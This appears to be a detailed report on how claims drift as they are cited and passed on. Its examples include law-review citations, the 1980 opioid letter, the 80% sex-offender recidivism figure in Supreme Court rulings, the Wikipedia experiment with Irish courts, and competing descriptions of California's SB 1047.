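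These numbers measure why authors cite, not how accurately they cite. Reporting that 98% of law-review citations are wrong would be a serious misquotation, since a footnote that supports a passing remark can be accurate. The "hearsay" footnotes still matter for accuracy because they build citation chains. If a writer supports a description of a bill by citing an article whose author took the description from somewhere else, a cite-checker who opens the article will find the words and approve the footnote.

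### Correcting a published article

When a law review publishes an error, the correction often fails to reach readers. In *Correcting the Record*, Sinder (2020) checked copies in print and in the main legal databases of six articles that journals had corrected or retracted, or whose authors had been caught plagiarising. All six still had at least one copy that was neither corrected nor marked.

One of the errors overstated the scope of a plan. A 2017 article in the *California Law Review* said that the Smithsonian had decided to digitise its collection of more than 137 million objects in 3-D. The journal later printed a correction saying that the plan covered parts of the collection and that only some of the objects would be in 3-D. When Sinder checked, the database Westlaw had the corrected sentence, with no sign of the change. The databases LexisNexis and HeinOnline, the journal's own website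 and the law school's archive still had the old one. HeinOnline also had the correction, but at the end of a different article two issues later.

In a more serious case, a 2008 article in the *Tulane Law Review* claimed that campaign donations had influenced some justices of the Louisiana Supreme Court. Its data contained many coding errors, and the journal printed a notice that these called "some or all" of the conclusions into question. The law school's dean had said the notice would be linked to the electronic copies if possible. Sinder found no notice in any of the three databases, so a researcher who downloaded the article from them would have had no warning.

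Sinder found her cases through news stories, colleagues' suggestions and searches for correction notices, so six out of six is not a rate for law reviews in general. She did not set out to find failures, though. These were the first and only examples she examined, and she expected careful corrections in some of them because they had received so much publicity. She points out that student editors usually serve for one year with little training, and that correction requests often reach people who did not work on the original article. One footnote in her own article mistakenly imagines the Library of Congress asking for a correction to the statement about "its collection", which belonged to the Smithsonian.

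### Services that track court decisions

Lawyers use services called *citators* to check whether a court decision is still good law. A citator lists the later cases that cite the decision and labels how each one treated it. A later court may criticise the decision, overrule it so that it no longer stands, or *distinguish* it, which means leaving it standing but finding that it doesn't apply because the facts are different.

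In 2018 Paul Hellyer tested three commercial citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. He took 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of the services had labelled the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative. All three had labelled it negative in only 53 pairs, or 15%, according to a review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal that discusses legal scholarship.

The 85% figure measures how often the citators disagreed, not how often they were wrong. Hellyer left out all the pairs that none of the services had flagged, where they agreed by definition. And when one service wrongly flags a harmless citation, the two that do not flag it are right. So he read the opinions himself to see which labels were correct. Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the truly negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds.

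Some of the mistakes were serious. The sample included four decisions that the US Supreme Court had later overruled. Each service labelled at least one of them as something other than overruled, and one service did so for three. Jotwell's reviewer adds that such mistakes can cause a service to mislabel other cases. The services may have improved since 2018, but the results show that professional editors who work directly from primary sources can get a decision's legal status wrong. Hellyer thought the greatest problem was interpreting what a later case had done to an earlier one, more than finding the later case.

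### What an audit of writing on AI law would need

None of these legal studies measured how often a footnote's source supports the sentence it is attached to. Harrison and Mashburn classified the purposes of citations, Sinder traced corrections, and Hellyer tested labels in databases. The medical rate is not a substitute for that measurement. Law reviews could do better than medical journals, because legal authors usually cite an exact page or section and students may check it. But writing about AI law could do worse, because laws change after people write about them and many newsletters and briefings have no cite-checkers.

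An audit could settle this, but it would have to do more than the medical audits did. The auditors would need to compare each claim with both the cited page and the version of the law in force when the author was writing. They would have to grade legal status separately from content, because a writer can describe a duty correctly and still be wrong about whether it applies yet. They would also have to count the claims they checked, or their rate would have the same problem as the 25.4%. Drawing the sample might be the hardest part, because much of this writing appears in client briefings and blog posts without reference lists, and a conventional audit can't check a claim that has no citation.

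## Claims traced from source to citation

Audits cannot show how an error spreads, so researchers pick one claim, collect the texts that repeat it and trace it back to its source. They have done this in detail for claims about a muscle disease, addiction to painkillers and repeat sex offences.

The researchers chose these claims because they were influential and seemed badly supported, so the three cases are good evidence of how drift happens but can't show how often it happens. When somebody checks a claim and drops it, there is usually no record of it and no reason to write a paper about it.

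### A protein in muscle disease

Many specialists came to believe that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also contributes to a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis. They thought that patients' muscle fibres produce the protein, which then injures the fibres. Greenberg (2009) traced this belief through the medical literature in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*.

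Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, searched a database of medical papers and found 242 that discussed whether beta amyloid or two related molecules are abnormally present in these patients' muscles. He collected every statement on the question and every citation given in support, and graded each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked this work for 17% of the papers. Greenberg then built a network with the papers as points and the citations as links between them.

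Of the network's 675 citations, 636 are supportive, 18 neutral and 21 critical. The evidence was more divided. Greenberg compared ten papers that contained experimental data on the question. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this group, or about 50 each, compared with about two for each critical paper.

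Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories. Across the three, researchers found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of 35 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones. In one of these, the researchers reported that immune cells invading the muscle produced beta amyloid, and that this also happened in other inflammatory muscle diseases. They later cited other experimental papers about beta amyloid 104 times, but never this one.

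Greenberg gave names to the distortions he found. He groups the last four in the table under the heading of "invention".

| Distortion | What the citing author does | Example from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignores papers that conflict with the claim | Six critical papers share 6% of the citations |
| Amplification | Supports the claim by citing papers that contain no data on it | Most chains of citations run through a few review articles |
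| Citation diversion | Cites a paper but changes its meaning | Three papers cite a study as confirmation, though it found none of the protein in three of its five patients |
| Citation transmutation | Turns a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | "May represent early changes" becomes "precedes" |
| Dead end citation | Cites a paper that doesn't address the point | Nine of 37 citations about when the protein appears |
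| Back door invention | Presents abstracts as if they were full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

He also describes "title invention", in which authors announce an experimental result in a paper's title although the paper reports no such experiment.

Citation transmutation is the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact "through citation alone". If beta amyloid causes the disease, it should appear before the other damage. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had written that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes". Another paper cited this work and stated as fact that the deposits come before the holes that form in diseased fibres. The cited work had only suggested this order, and its evidence did not establish it. Readers are less likely than usual to notice the lost hedge because the sentence has a footnote.

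Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains of citations linking one paper to another. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. These totals exaggerate the imbalance, because one citation of a review article adds a path for every chain that already runs through the review. The three diverted citations in the table account for 7,848 paths. The split of 636 citations to 21 is a better measure of what authors wrote. The paths better show where the claim spread, since 95% of them pass through four reviews by one research group, while four papers picked at random would carry about 8%.

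Greenberg tested how much the citation bias mattered by simulating a network in which authors who made the claim also acknowledged the critical findings available to them. He ranked papers by a method similar to the one search engines use to find authoritative web pages. The top ten papers in the real network all supported the claim, but five of the six critical papers also became authorities in the simulated network.

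Greenberg found the same habits in grant proposals. He asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 funded proposals and received nine, eight of which contained citation bias or invention. One applicant justified the research by stating that the protein builds up early, and cited a paper in which this was only a hypothesis. The agency released only the proposals that seemed most relevant to the belief, so eight out of nine can't be taken as the rate for grant proposals in general.

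Greenberg did no experiments on the muscle disease and did not show that the belief is false; his title calls the belief's authority unfounded. He admits that some of his classifications are debatable. The study that three papers cited as confirmation did find the protein in a few fibres of two patients, so an author could argue that it confirmed something.

The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, soon misreported Greenberg's study. It said the belief concerned the muscles of "Alzheimer's patients", but the patients have a different disease. Greenberg mentions Alzheimer's disease only to explain what beta amyloid is.

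Other researchers have used his method to study research on an operation that removes bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from the reference lists of 51 follow-up studies of the operation. The studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations. This suggests that the pattern is not limited to research on one muscle disease, although this claim was not chosen at random either.

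### A letter about addiction

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University Medical Center. They had records on 39,946 hospital patients. Roughly a third of these patients had received narcotics, according to a *BMJ* editorial by Becker. Porter and Jick reported only four documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it.

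The letter concerned people who took opioids in hospital, mostly for a short time and with staff watching. It was poor evidence about patients who take them at home for months for chronic pain, yet many later authors used it as evidence about those patients.

In 2017 Pamela Leung of the University of Toronto and colleagues examined every citation of the letter they could find, 608 in all, with two reviewers grading each one independently. Inverse, a news site, reported that 439 of these, or 72%, used the letter to support the safety of opioids. Nearly 500 did not mention that the patients were in hospital, according to *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter* in The Cullman Times. The two groups must therefore overlap, and at least about half of the 608 used the letter as reassurance and omitted the hospital setting.

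This dropped condition widened the claim from hospital patients to anyone who takes opioids. Leaving out the hospital was not always an error, since some authors may have cited the letter for another purpose. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe pills for long-term back pain could decide differently after learning that the patients were in a hospital.

Leung and colleagues believe that these citations "contributed to the North American opioid crisis" by easing doctors' worries about addiction. That is plausible, but a count of citations can't show what doctors read or why they prescribed. The Washington Times (2017) reported that citations of the letter rose sizably after the painkiller OxyContin came onto the market in 1995. Demand for reassurance about a new drug may therefore have led to more citations, and the citations may also have led to more prescribing. The public radio station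 WNYC, in *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets*, reported the finding without this caution, saying that misrepresentations of the letter "led to a dramatic increase" in opioid prescribing.

Other reports of the Leung study, or of the letter itself, changed different details:

- Inverse summarised the letter as being about patients with chronic pain, which is close to the mistake that Leung and colleagues had just counted.
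- The Christian Science Monitor, in *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter*, wrote that nearly 40,000 patients had received the drugs. That is the total number of patients, and using it makes addiction look about a third as common as the letter's figures imply.
- Rutgers University's alcohol studies centre, in *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin*, gave the right group of patients, "11,000+", but reported two addictions instead of four and took a sentence off the letter.

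These writers were describing a well-known case of misquotation, and the letter is short enough to read in a minute.

### The 80% figure

Robert Freeman-Longo, a counsellor, ran a treatment programme for sex offenders in an Oregon prison. In a 1986 article for the American magazine *Psychology Today*, he and a therapist from the programme wrote that most untreated sex offenders commit more offences after release, "indeed, as many as 80% do". *Frightening and High* (Ellman and Ellman, 2015) traced the number's later history and found that the article gave no source for it. The sentence also did not make clear whether "offenses" meant sex offences or crimes of any kind.

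Two years later the figure appeared in the preface to *A Practitioner's Guide to Treating the Incarcerated Male Sex Offender* (1988), published by the National Institute of Corrections, an agency of the US Justice Department. The preface gives the rate as "around 80%", which turns an upper limit into an estimate. It credits Freeman-Longo by name and job title but does not mention the magazine. It also warns that this figure, and a much lower one for treated offenders, might be exaggerated. A notice at the front says the opinions are the authors' and not necessarily the Department's.

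Liptak (2017), in *Not a Lot of Evidence Behind a Supreme Court Ruling*, reported that the manual's 231 pages contain many reoffending rates, a lot of them in single digits, and that only one source put the rate at 80%.

The figure then appeared in a US Supreme Court case. Robert Lile, a prisoner in Kansas, had refused to disclose his full sexual history for a treatment programme, and the prison moved to cut his privileges and transfer him to a higher-security unit. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government at the Court, filed a brief supporting Kansas. Ellman and Ellman report that the brief cites the manual for the high reoffending rate, and they think Justice Anthony Kennedy probably found the reference there. The legal scholar Allison Orr Larsen has documented how the Court takes facts from such briefs.

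The wording makes it more likely that Kennedy took the 80% figure from the Department of Justice's brief in *McKune v. Lile*. In that brief, government lawyers wrote that sex offenders who re-enter society are "much more likely to repeat the offense of conviction" than other felons. Kennedy's opinion contains a very similar sentence, supported by the same two statistical reports. Both texts also cite the same page of the manual for the view that treatment works. These similarities don't prove that he took the figure from the brief, but they would be a surprising coincidence if he had worked independently.

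In *McKune v. Lile* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled for Kansas. Kennedy wrote that the rate for untreated offenders "has been estimated to be as high as 80%". In his citation he quoted the manual's warning about exaggeration, but in the main text he called the risk "frightening and high". Only three other justices joined his opinion, so it lacked a majority.

The next year, in *Smith v. Doe* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld an Alaskan law that put sex offenders on a public register, including people convicted before the law existed. Kennedy, now writing for a majority of five justices, quoted his own earlier phrase: "The risk of recidivism posed by sex offenders is 'frightening and high.'" He left out the 80% figure and the word "untreated". The two men who challenged the register had both completed treatment programmes, so even if the figure had been correct for untreated offenders, it would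 have been weak evidence about them.

Ellman and Ellman searched a legal database and found the phrase "frightening and high" in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs in 101 cases. The count covers the phrase, not the 80% figure, and includes any judges and lawyers who quoted it to disagree. But many courts did rely on it. Iowa's Supreme Court wrote that "numerous authorities have acknowledged" the high risk, but the only authority it cited for the phrase was *Smith*. A reader of the Iowa decision would think the claim had several independent sources when they shared a common origin.

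The Solicitor General's brief in *Smith* also described sex offenders as "the least likely to be cured" and "the most likely to reoffend", and credited the Justice Department. Ellman and Ellman traced these words to an even weaker source, a speech by a Texas state senator at a 1998 conference, where she introduced them with "I like to say". The Department had published the speeches with a notice that they did not necessarily reflect its views. A California ballot measure later repeated the wording unchanged but attributed it to a Justice Department report, and California's Supreme Court adopted that attribution.

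### How high the risk is

Research has found much lower rates than 80%. Ellman and Ellman rely mainly on an analysis by the Canadian researcher Karl Hanson and colleagues, who combined 21 studies of 7,740 sex offenders. Of those classed as high-risk by a standard test on release, about 20% committed a new sex offence within five years and 32% within 15. About 5% of low-risk offenders did so within 15 years. These figures count charges or convictions, depending on the study, so they miss unreported offences.

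The Court's broader point, that sex offenders are more likely than other offenders to be arrested for a new sex crime, is easier to defend. Kennedy also cited government statistics for it in *Smith*. Liptak describes a 2014 Justice Department report in which police arrested 5.3% of released sex offenders for another sex offence within three years, compared with 1.3% of other released prisoners. The figure for sex offenders rose to 27% over 20 years. In a later government study that followed prisoners for nine years, sex offenders were three times as likely as others to be rearrested for a sex offence, but less likely to be rearrested overall. The Prison Policy Initiative, in *BJS fuels myths about sex offense recidivism, contradicting its own new data*, complains that officials emphasised the first finding over the second.

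The evidence is mixed, even on relative risk. Ellman and Ellman cite a study of prisoners released in Ontario in which 3.7% of sex offenders and 3.2% of other offenders committed a sex offence over about four and a half years, a difference that chance could explain. At the other extreme, the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Commitment of Sexually Dangerous Persons*, a briefing for members of Congress, describes studies in which almost all sex offenders eventually reoffend. Hanson's long-term data are inconsistent with this, since none of the high-risk offenders who stayed offence-free for 16 years were found to have reoffended later.

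So a legislature could reasonably believe that sex offenders are more likely than other released prisoners to commit further sex crimes. This claim about relative risk can be true even when the absolute risk is low. It does not support a rate of 80%, or describing everyone on a register the same way.

Freeman-Longo, who now goes by Longo, said in a 2016 newspaper interview that the number did not reflect recent research and should not guide policy. Reason's *'I'm Appalled,' Says Source of Phony Number* quotes his reaction to the Court's use of a popular magazine: "I'm appalled that this could happen." He still maintained that 80% had been the top of the range in research at the time, but named no studies. Barbara Schwartz, the manual's editor, said that she had been unable to find data on reoffending and "just made up a model". Courts were using Longo's number to defend public registers,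 which he had opposed for years and thought harmful.

### Where the errors entered and why they lasted

The three claims went wrong at different points, and different checks would have caught them. Porter and Jick described their own hospital patients, but later authors left out the hospital setting. Anyone who read the letter could have corrected the omission. The 80% figure never had any evidence behind it, so comparing the manual with the court opinion would not have revealed the problem. A lawyer had to trace the figure one step further back, to an article that the manual's preface didn't name.

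Checking sources would have helped least with the claim about the muscle disease. The four supportive papers reported what most authors cited them for, so those citations would pass a conventional audit. The missing evidence was in other papers, so a reader also had to search for contrary studies.

All three claims gained credibility from a respected name. A short letter appeared in a leading medical journal, and a manual carried the Justice Department's name even though the department had disclaimed the opinions in it. The claims were also useful to the people who repeated them. Grant applicants needed a strong hypothesis, and a counsellor's high figure for untreated offenders made his own programme look effective. According to The Christian Science Monitor, opioid manufacturers frequently used the letter to persuade doctors. This doesn't prove that anyone knew a claim was weak, but people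 have little reason to check a source that already supports their case.

Correction was slow partly because it was often nobody's job. No paper on the muscle disease tried to rebut the critical findings. Authors ignored them, and Greenberg suggests that the researchers who reported them had little more to write about something they had not found. The opioid letter had been in print for 37 years when Leung and colleagues published their count. The journal then added a warning to it, a step Becker calls "unprecedented". Retracting the letter would not have fixed the main problem, which was in hundreds of articles by other people. *MyCites* proposes a system for marking and reporting inaccurate citations, which would at least let readers of the citing articles see the complaint.

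Courts face another obstacle because, as Liptak points out, lower courts generally accept what the Supreme Court says about facts as well as law. Reason's *Dangerous Assumption* raised doubts about the government's claims while *Smith* was still before the Court. A federal appeals court in Cincinnati did not write until 2016 that recent studies cast "significant doubt" on the phrase, in a decision striking down part of Michigan's sex-offender law as applied to people with older convictions. Michigan asked the Supreme Court to overturn that decision, and the state's lawyers wrote in the first paragraph of the petition that the risk "remains 'frightening and high.'"

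## Experiments on how claims change when passed on

Tracing a claim can show where its wording changed, but usually not why. An author who misreports a paper may have relied on someone else's summary or misread the paper itself. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare writers who had a summary with similar writers who did not.

### Scoring 13 million citations

Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, used software to compare sentences in scientific papers with the findings they cite. They began with about 42 million English-language papers. One program picked out sentences that give background from a single earlier paper and end with the citation. Another picked out the cited paper's results and conclusions, about 30% of its sentences.

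A third program then scored how closely the citing sentence matched each of these findings. Jurgens and three other researchers had trained it for an earlier study, using pairs of sentences rated by people. A score of 5 means that the two sentences contain completely the same information, 3 that the information is somewhat similar, and 1 that it is completely different. Authors rarely say which sentence of a paper they are citing, so Chen and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring finding for each citing sentence. This left about 13 million pairs, most of which scored around 3.5.

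Two of their examples show how hard the scores are to interpret. In a pair that scored 4.1, a review says that hearing music before birth "might prevent" traits of autism, while the study it cites found only an association with fewer autistic-like behaviours. An auditor could object to the change from association to prevention, but the score is high because both sentences are about the same finding. In a pair that scored 2.8, both sentences describe a weakness of one type of brain scan, but the cause given in the citing sentence is changes within a person, such as diet or the time of day, while the cause given in the matched sentence is differences between scanners. The author may have misreported the paper, or the program may have picked the wrong sentence.

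Chen and colleagues warn that their scores "do not directly correspond" to miscitation, because a single number combines differences in topic, generality and accuracy. The scores therefore can't be converted into an error rate. A description of the EU's emotion-recognition ban that left out the medical exception might score well on such a scale, because the rest of the sentence would match the source.

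The scores are more useful for comparing groups of citations. The table lists some of the differences that remained after a regression adjusted for other factors.

| Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Citing paper is in medicine, not physics | +0.231 |
| Citing paper is a review article, not a conference paper | +0.048 |
| Both papers are in the same field | +0.029 |
| Cited paper is free to read | +0.024 |
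| The two papers share an author | +0.017 |
| Gap between the two papers is ten years longer | −0.07 |

Scores were also slightly lower when the cited paper was famous or the first author was well established, and they were highest for medium-sized teams. Chen and colleagues think authors describe a paper more faithfully when it is familiar and easy to get. They treat the result for shared authors as a check on the method, because people should know their own work best. The difference is in the expected direction but so small that either familiarity matters little or the score barely detects it. Together, the factors explain only about 5% of the variation.

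The high scores of review articles are consistent with Greenberg's finding that a few reviews spread the unfounded belief about muscle disease, because a review can describe every paper it cites faithfully and still leave out the papers that disagree.

### Papers that also cite an intermediary

Chen and colleagues then tested whether authors describe a paper less faithfully when they also use someone else's account of it. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and year, that cite the same claim from the same original paper. One paper in each pair cites only the original, while the other also cites an intermediary, a third paper that itself cites the original. Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average for fidelity to the original.

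This difference is very small on a scale from 1 to 5. It is about twice the difference between citing within one's own field and citing outside it, and about the same as the difference the regression gives for a cited paper that is nine years older. It is roughly a quarter of the typical variation between citations that the regression could not explain. If scores vary about as much in the matched pairs, and we picked at random one paper that cites an intermediary and one that doesn't, the first would score lower about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if intermediaries made no difference.

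An average can also hide a few large changes. Scores would fall by 0.06 on average if every author lost a little detail, but also if 6% of authors lost a full point and the rest lost nothing. The second pattern would be much more worrying for anyone who relies on secondhand claims, and the average doesn't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

The comparison is a *quasi-experiment*, because Chen and colleagues did not decide who cited an intermediary. Authors who cite more of the literature may write in more general terms, which would lower their scores even if they had read the original carefully. But 0.06 may be too low, because an author who copies a claim from an intermediary may cite only the original and would then be counted as having used it directly.

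Papers also scored lower when the intermediary itself had described the original less faithfully. Copying from intermediaries would produce this pattern, but both authors could also have struggled with the same hard-to-paraphrase finding. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that they "establish" a "telephone effect", named after the children's game of whispering a message along a line. In their results section, they write more cautiously that intermediaries "may contribute" to low fidelity, which fits the evidence better.

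### Wikipedia and the Irish courts

In the experiment reported in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024), law students and staff at Maynooth University in Ireland drafted Wikipedia articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions that didn't already have one. The researchers grouped the decisions into 77 pairs from the same year and area of law with similar citation records. They then published one randomly chosen article from each pair and kept the other offline.

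Judges then cited the decisions with published Wikipedia articles more often than the others. The gap was about 0.12 citations per decision per month, or 23% of the average in the year before publication. If Wikipedia had no effect, a gap this large would still arise about 7% or 12% of the time, depending on the statistical model. Nearly all of the gap came from the High Court, where the increase was 66% and very unlikely to be due to chance. Thompson and colleagues found no effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. They suggest that High Court judges are more tempted by a quick summary because they have heavier workloads and fewer assistants.

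The increase is relative to decisions without articles. Courts decided fewer cases during the pandemic, and most of the articles went online in May 2020, only seven months before the study ended. In one of the models, monthly High Court citations rose by about 0.04 for decisions with articles and fell by about 0.09 for the rest, so much of the increase comes from the fall among decisions without articles. This doesn't undermine the result, because the pandemic should have affected both groups equally.

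A judge might have used Wikipedia only to find a decision and then read the original. To test this, Thompson and colleagues checked whether the judgments' wording resembled the articles'. They turned each text into a list of word frequencies, gave less weight to common words such as "the", and measured how similar the lists were. Because the students had also drafted the unpublished articles, the researchers could compare judgments with articles that no judge could have read.

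Judgments became more similar to the published articles than to the unpublished ones. The difference remained when the researchers removed passages quoted from the decisions themselves, which suggests that some of the students' own wording ended up in the judgments. This evidence is weaker than the citation counts. A result this strong had a 3.5% to 13.7% probability of arising by chance, depending on the version of the test, and it is hard to tell from the similarity scores how much wording the texts shared. A judge who found a decision through Wikipedia, read the original and discussed it at length would also share more vocabulary with the article.

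The trial shows that summaries influence courts, but not that they mislead them. *Trial by Internet*, an early draft of the study by Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, explains that law lecturers supervised the students and that both had access to the same legal materials as judges. The researchers thought the articles were unlikely to mislead anyone. But courts might rely just as readily on a summary written without supervision.

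### The judges' reply

RTÉ's *Study claims no 'Wikipedia effect' in rulings by Irish judges* describes a paper in which an Irish High Court judge, Richard Humphreys, and six current or former judicial assistants rejected the findings. They found that most citations in judgments come from the lawyers' written or oral submissions. That would not rule out an effect, since the lawyers could have used Wikipedia themselves. They also did their own count and found that citations of the two groups of decisions rose by the same amount, which is a more direct challenge.

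They also objected that the trial compared a long period before publication with a short one afterwards. This alone would not favour the decisions with articles, because both groups had the same periods, and Thompson and colleagues got similar results with a shorter earlier period. In a response announced in Maynooth University's *Colleagues reject judicial criticism of finding that Wikipedia influences the High Court’s* (2025), the researchers called the judges' concerns "ill-founded". According to Irish Legal News' *Fresh fuel poured on debate over Wikipedia influence on judgments*, they argue that lawyers alone could not have caused the effect.

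Their main evidence is that the articles clearly increased citations that supported a judge's conclusion, but not citations of decisions that the judge rejected or distinguished. If only lawyers had used Wikipedia, both kinds should have increased, because a judge has to answer both sides. But only about 2% of citations in the early draft's data were negative, so an increase among them would be hard to detect. Random selection makes it likely that the articles had some effect in the High Court. It is less clear whether judges, their assistants or lawyers read them. The best evidence would be the lawyers' submissions, which the researchers could not obtain.

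The figure for the overall effect also changed between versions of the study. The early draft gave 39%. Irish Legal News' *Wikipedia articles influencing decision-making of Irish judges* quoted a version that gave 25%, and Legal Cheek, a legal news site, quoted one that gave 21.8%. The final figure is 23%. The draft's estimate was only 0.064 extra citations a month, about half the final one, but it produced a higher percentage because the average it was compared with was much lower. The draft also called the overall result statistically significant, while the journal article calls its significance "marginal". In 2025 Irish Legal News still gave 25%, correctly attributing it to the 2022 paper but not mentioning the newer figure.

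### Chains of people

In a laboratory, researchers can control every step as information passes from person to person. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier studied how people pass on information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. In each chain of ten people, the first person learned about triclosan's benefits and harms and told the second, who told the third, and so on.

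As messages about triclosan passed from person to person, they became shorter and less accurate, and people at the ends of different chains heard quite different things. Impressions of how risky triclosan was were preserved better than the facts. Participants adjusted the message to fit what they already believed, which influenced the next person's judgement. In computer simulations based on this behaviour, slight leanings tended to become more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

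These people were talking, so they could not look anything up. A writer with a briefing open can copy its exact words and should lose less of a claim each time it is passed on. But the result suggests that a claim that fits a writer's view of AI regulation, as a burden or a safeguard, may keep its alarming or reassuring tone after its conditions are lost.

### Press releases

News about a scientific study often passes from the paper to a university press release and then to a journalist. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases on health-related research from 20 British universities with the original papers and 668 related news stories. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if its claims went further than the paper's.

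| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated if the press release did | News that exaggerated if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration therefore began in the press releases. Journalists added some of their own, but far less often when the press release was accurate. The papers may also have overstated their findings, which this method would miss because it treats the paper as the standard.

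The study was observational, so some research may have tempted both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Adams and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. For some releases, they proposed headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, and for some, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices did not always adopt the changes, and some releases in the comparison group were already cautious.

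As a result, the groups differed less than planned. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had proposed better-matched wording for the press release and 52% when they had not. When the researchers instead compared press releases by their final wording, the figures were 60% and 32%. The larger gap is closer to what a careful press release might achieve, but that comparison is no longer randomized, and press offices that accept cautious wording may differ in other ways. More accurate headlines and claims did not noticeably reduce news coverage, so a press officer would risk little by trying them.

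### Comparison with audits and traced cases

Audits and experiments both suggest that most claims stay fairly accurate when passed on once. Most of the 13 million citations received middling scores, and about five in six quotations in medicine pass an audit. Chen and colleagues cite an audit by Cobb and colleagues of 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals, which found that about 19% left out crucial nuance or misrepresented the earlier research. That is close to the failure rate in medicine, although the definitions differ.

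The traced cases look much worse, partly because researchers chose claims that had been badly distorted. The average loss can be small even if a few claims are distorted this much, and the opioid letter could have been one of them without noticeably affecting an average over millions of citations.

The findings from the different methods are most consistent on the importance of widely used summaries. Most citation paths in Greenberg's network ran through four reviews, a government brief probably brought the 80% reoffending figure to the US Supreme Court, and in the press-release study one text shaped many later ones. Later writers often repeated the distorted claim quite accurately. Participants in the triclosan experiment instead changed the message gradually, perhaps because they had no text to copy.

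No study cited here has tested what happens when a legal summary contains a mistake. An experiment could give volunteers accurate or faulty summaries of an AI law, along with a link to the statute, and record how many open the link. This would be safer than publishing articles that omit an exception to see whether judgments omit it too, which could harm people whose cases are before the court.

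## Claims about AI bills in California and New York

AI bills are hard to describe accurately because legislators keep rewriting them and because many of the people describing them want them to pass or fail. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act show both problems.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Legislators amended it eight times by early July and again in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

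### The jail claim

In June 2024 the startup accelerator Y Combinator wrote a letter against the bill, and about 140 AI startups also signed the letter. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quotes a warning from the letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

The California Legislature did include a yearly certification of compliance "under penalty of perjury" in a version of the bill from before July. The text of 3 July kept this duty and required a senior officer to certify, among other things, the harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable" and the risk that the company's safety protocol would not prevent them. Officers would therefore have had to make something close to a forecast under penalty of perjury.

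A wrong forecast is not perjury, because perjury requires the speaker to know that the statement is false. If a company honestly failed to foresee that criminals would use its model to attack a power grid, its officer would have committed no crime under the bill. Y Combinator left out the knowledge requirement, so by its account the officer could go to jail.

Reports differ on the letter's wording. In Silicon Republic's version, developers "often cannot predict" how people will use their models. Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) has the same sentence without "often". Either someone dropped the word while copying or the letter existed in two drafts.

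Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the jail claim "categorically false" and wrote, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." He was right about that, but he made the claim sound stronger than it was when he wrote that it was about a bill that "will send model developers to prison". Y Combinator had written "could", as Wiener's quotation further down shows.

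Wiener also described his bill as narrower than it was. He wrote that the state's attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill contained no such limit when he wrote this on 1 July, or after it was amended two days later. Under both versions, the attorney general could seek a fine for violations from 2026 onwards even if they had harmed nobody. Only some remedies, such as deleting a model, required harm or an imminent risk. Goldman (2024) quoted Wiener's sentence two weeks later in the Fortune article *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, attributing it correctly but not comparing it with the bill.

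### What the opponents saw in the text

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) answered Wiener in a letter on 2 August. The firm conceded that he was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct". It still objected that officers would have to make "judgment calls" about which risks to list, and might face prosecution "if they fail to include some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood" (a16z, 2024).

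This is a better argument than Y Combinator's, because it concerns leaving a risk out of a sworn document. Suppose a company's tests had produced some evidence that its model could help with a cyberattack, and the officer left this out. A prosecutor could argue that the officer knew the assessment was false, and the officer could reply that the risk was too remote to count. The bill gave little guidance on who was right. Still, "regardless of likelihood" is an overstatement, since officers had to describe only harms that the model might "reasonably" cause or enable.

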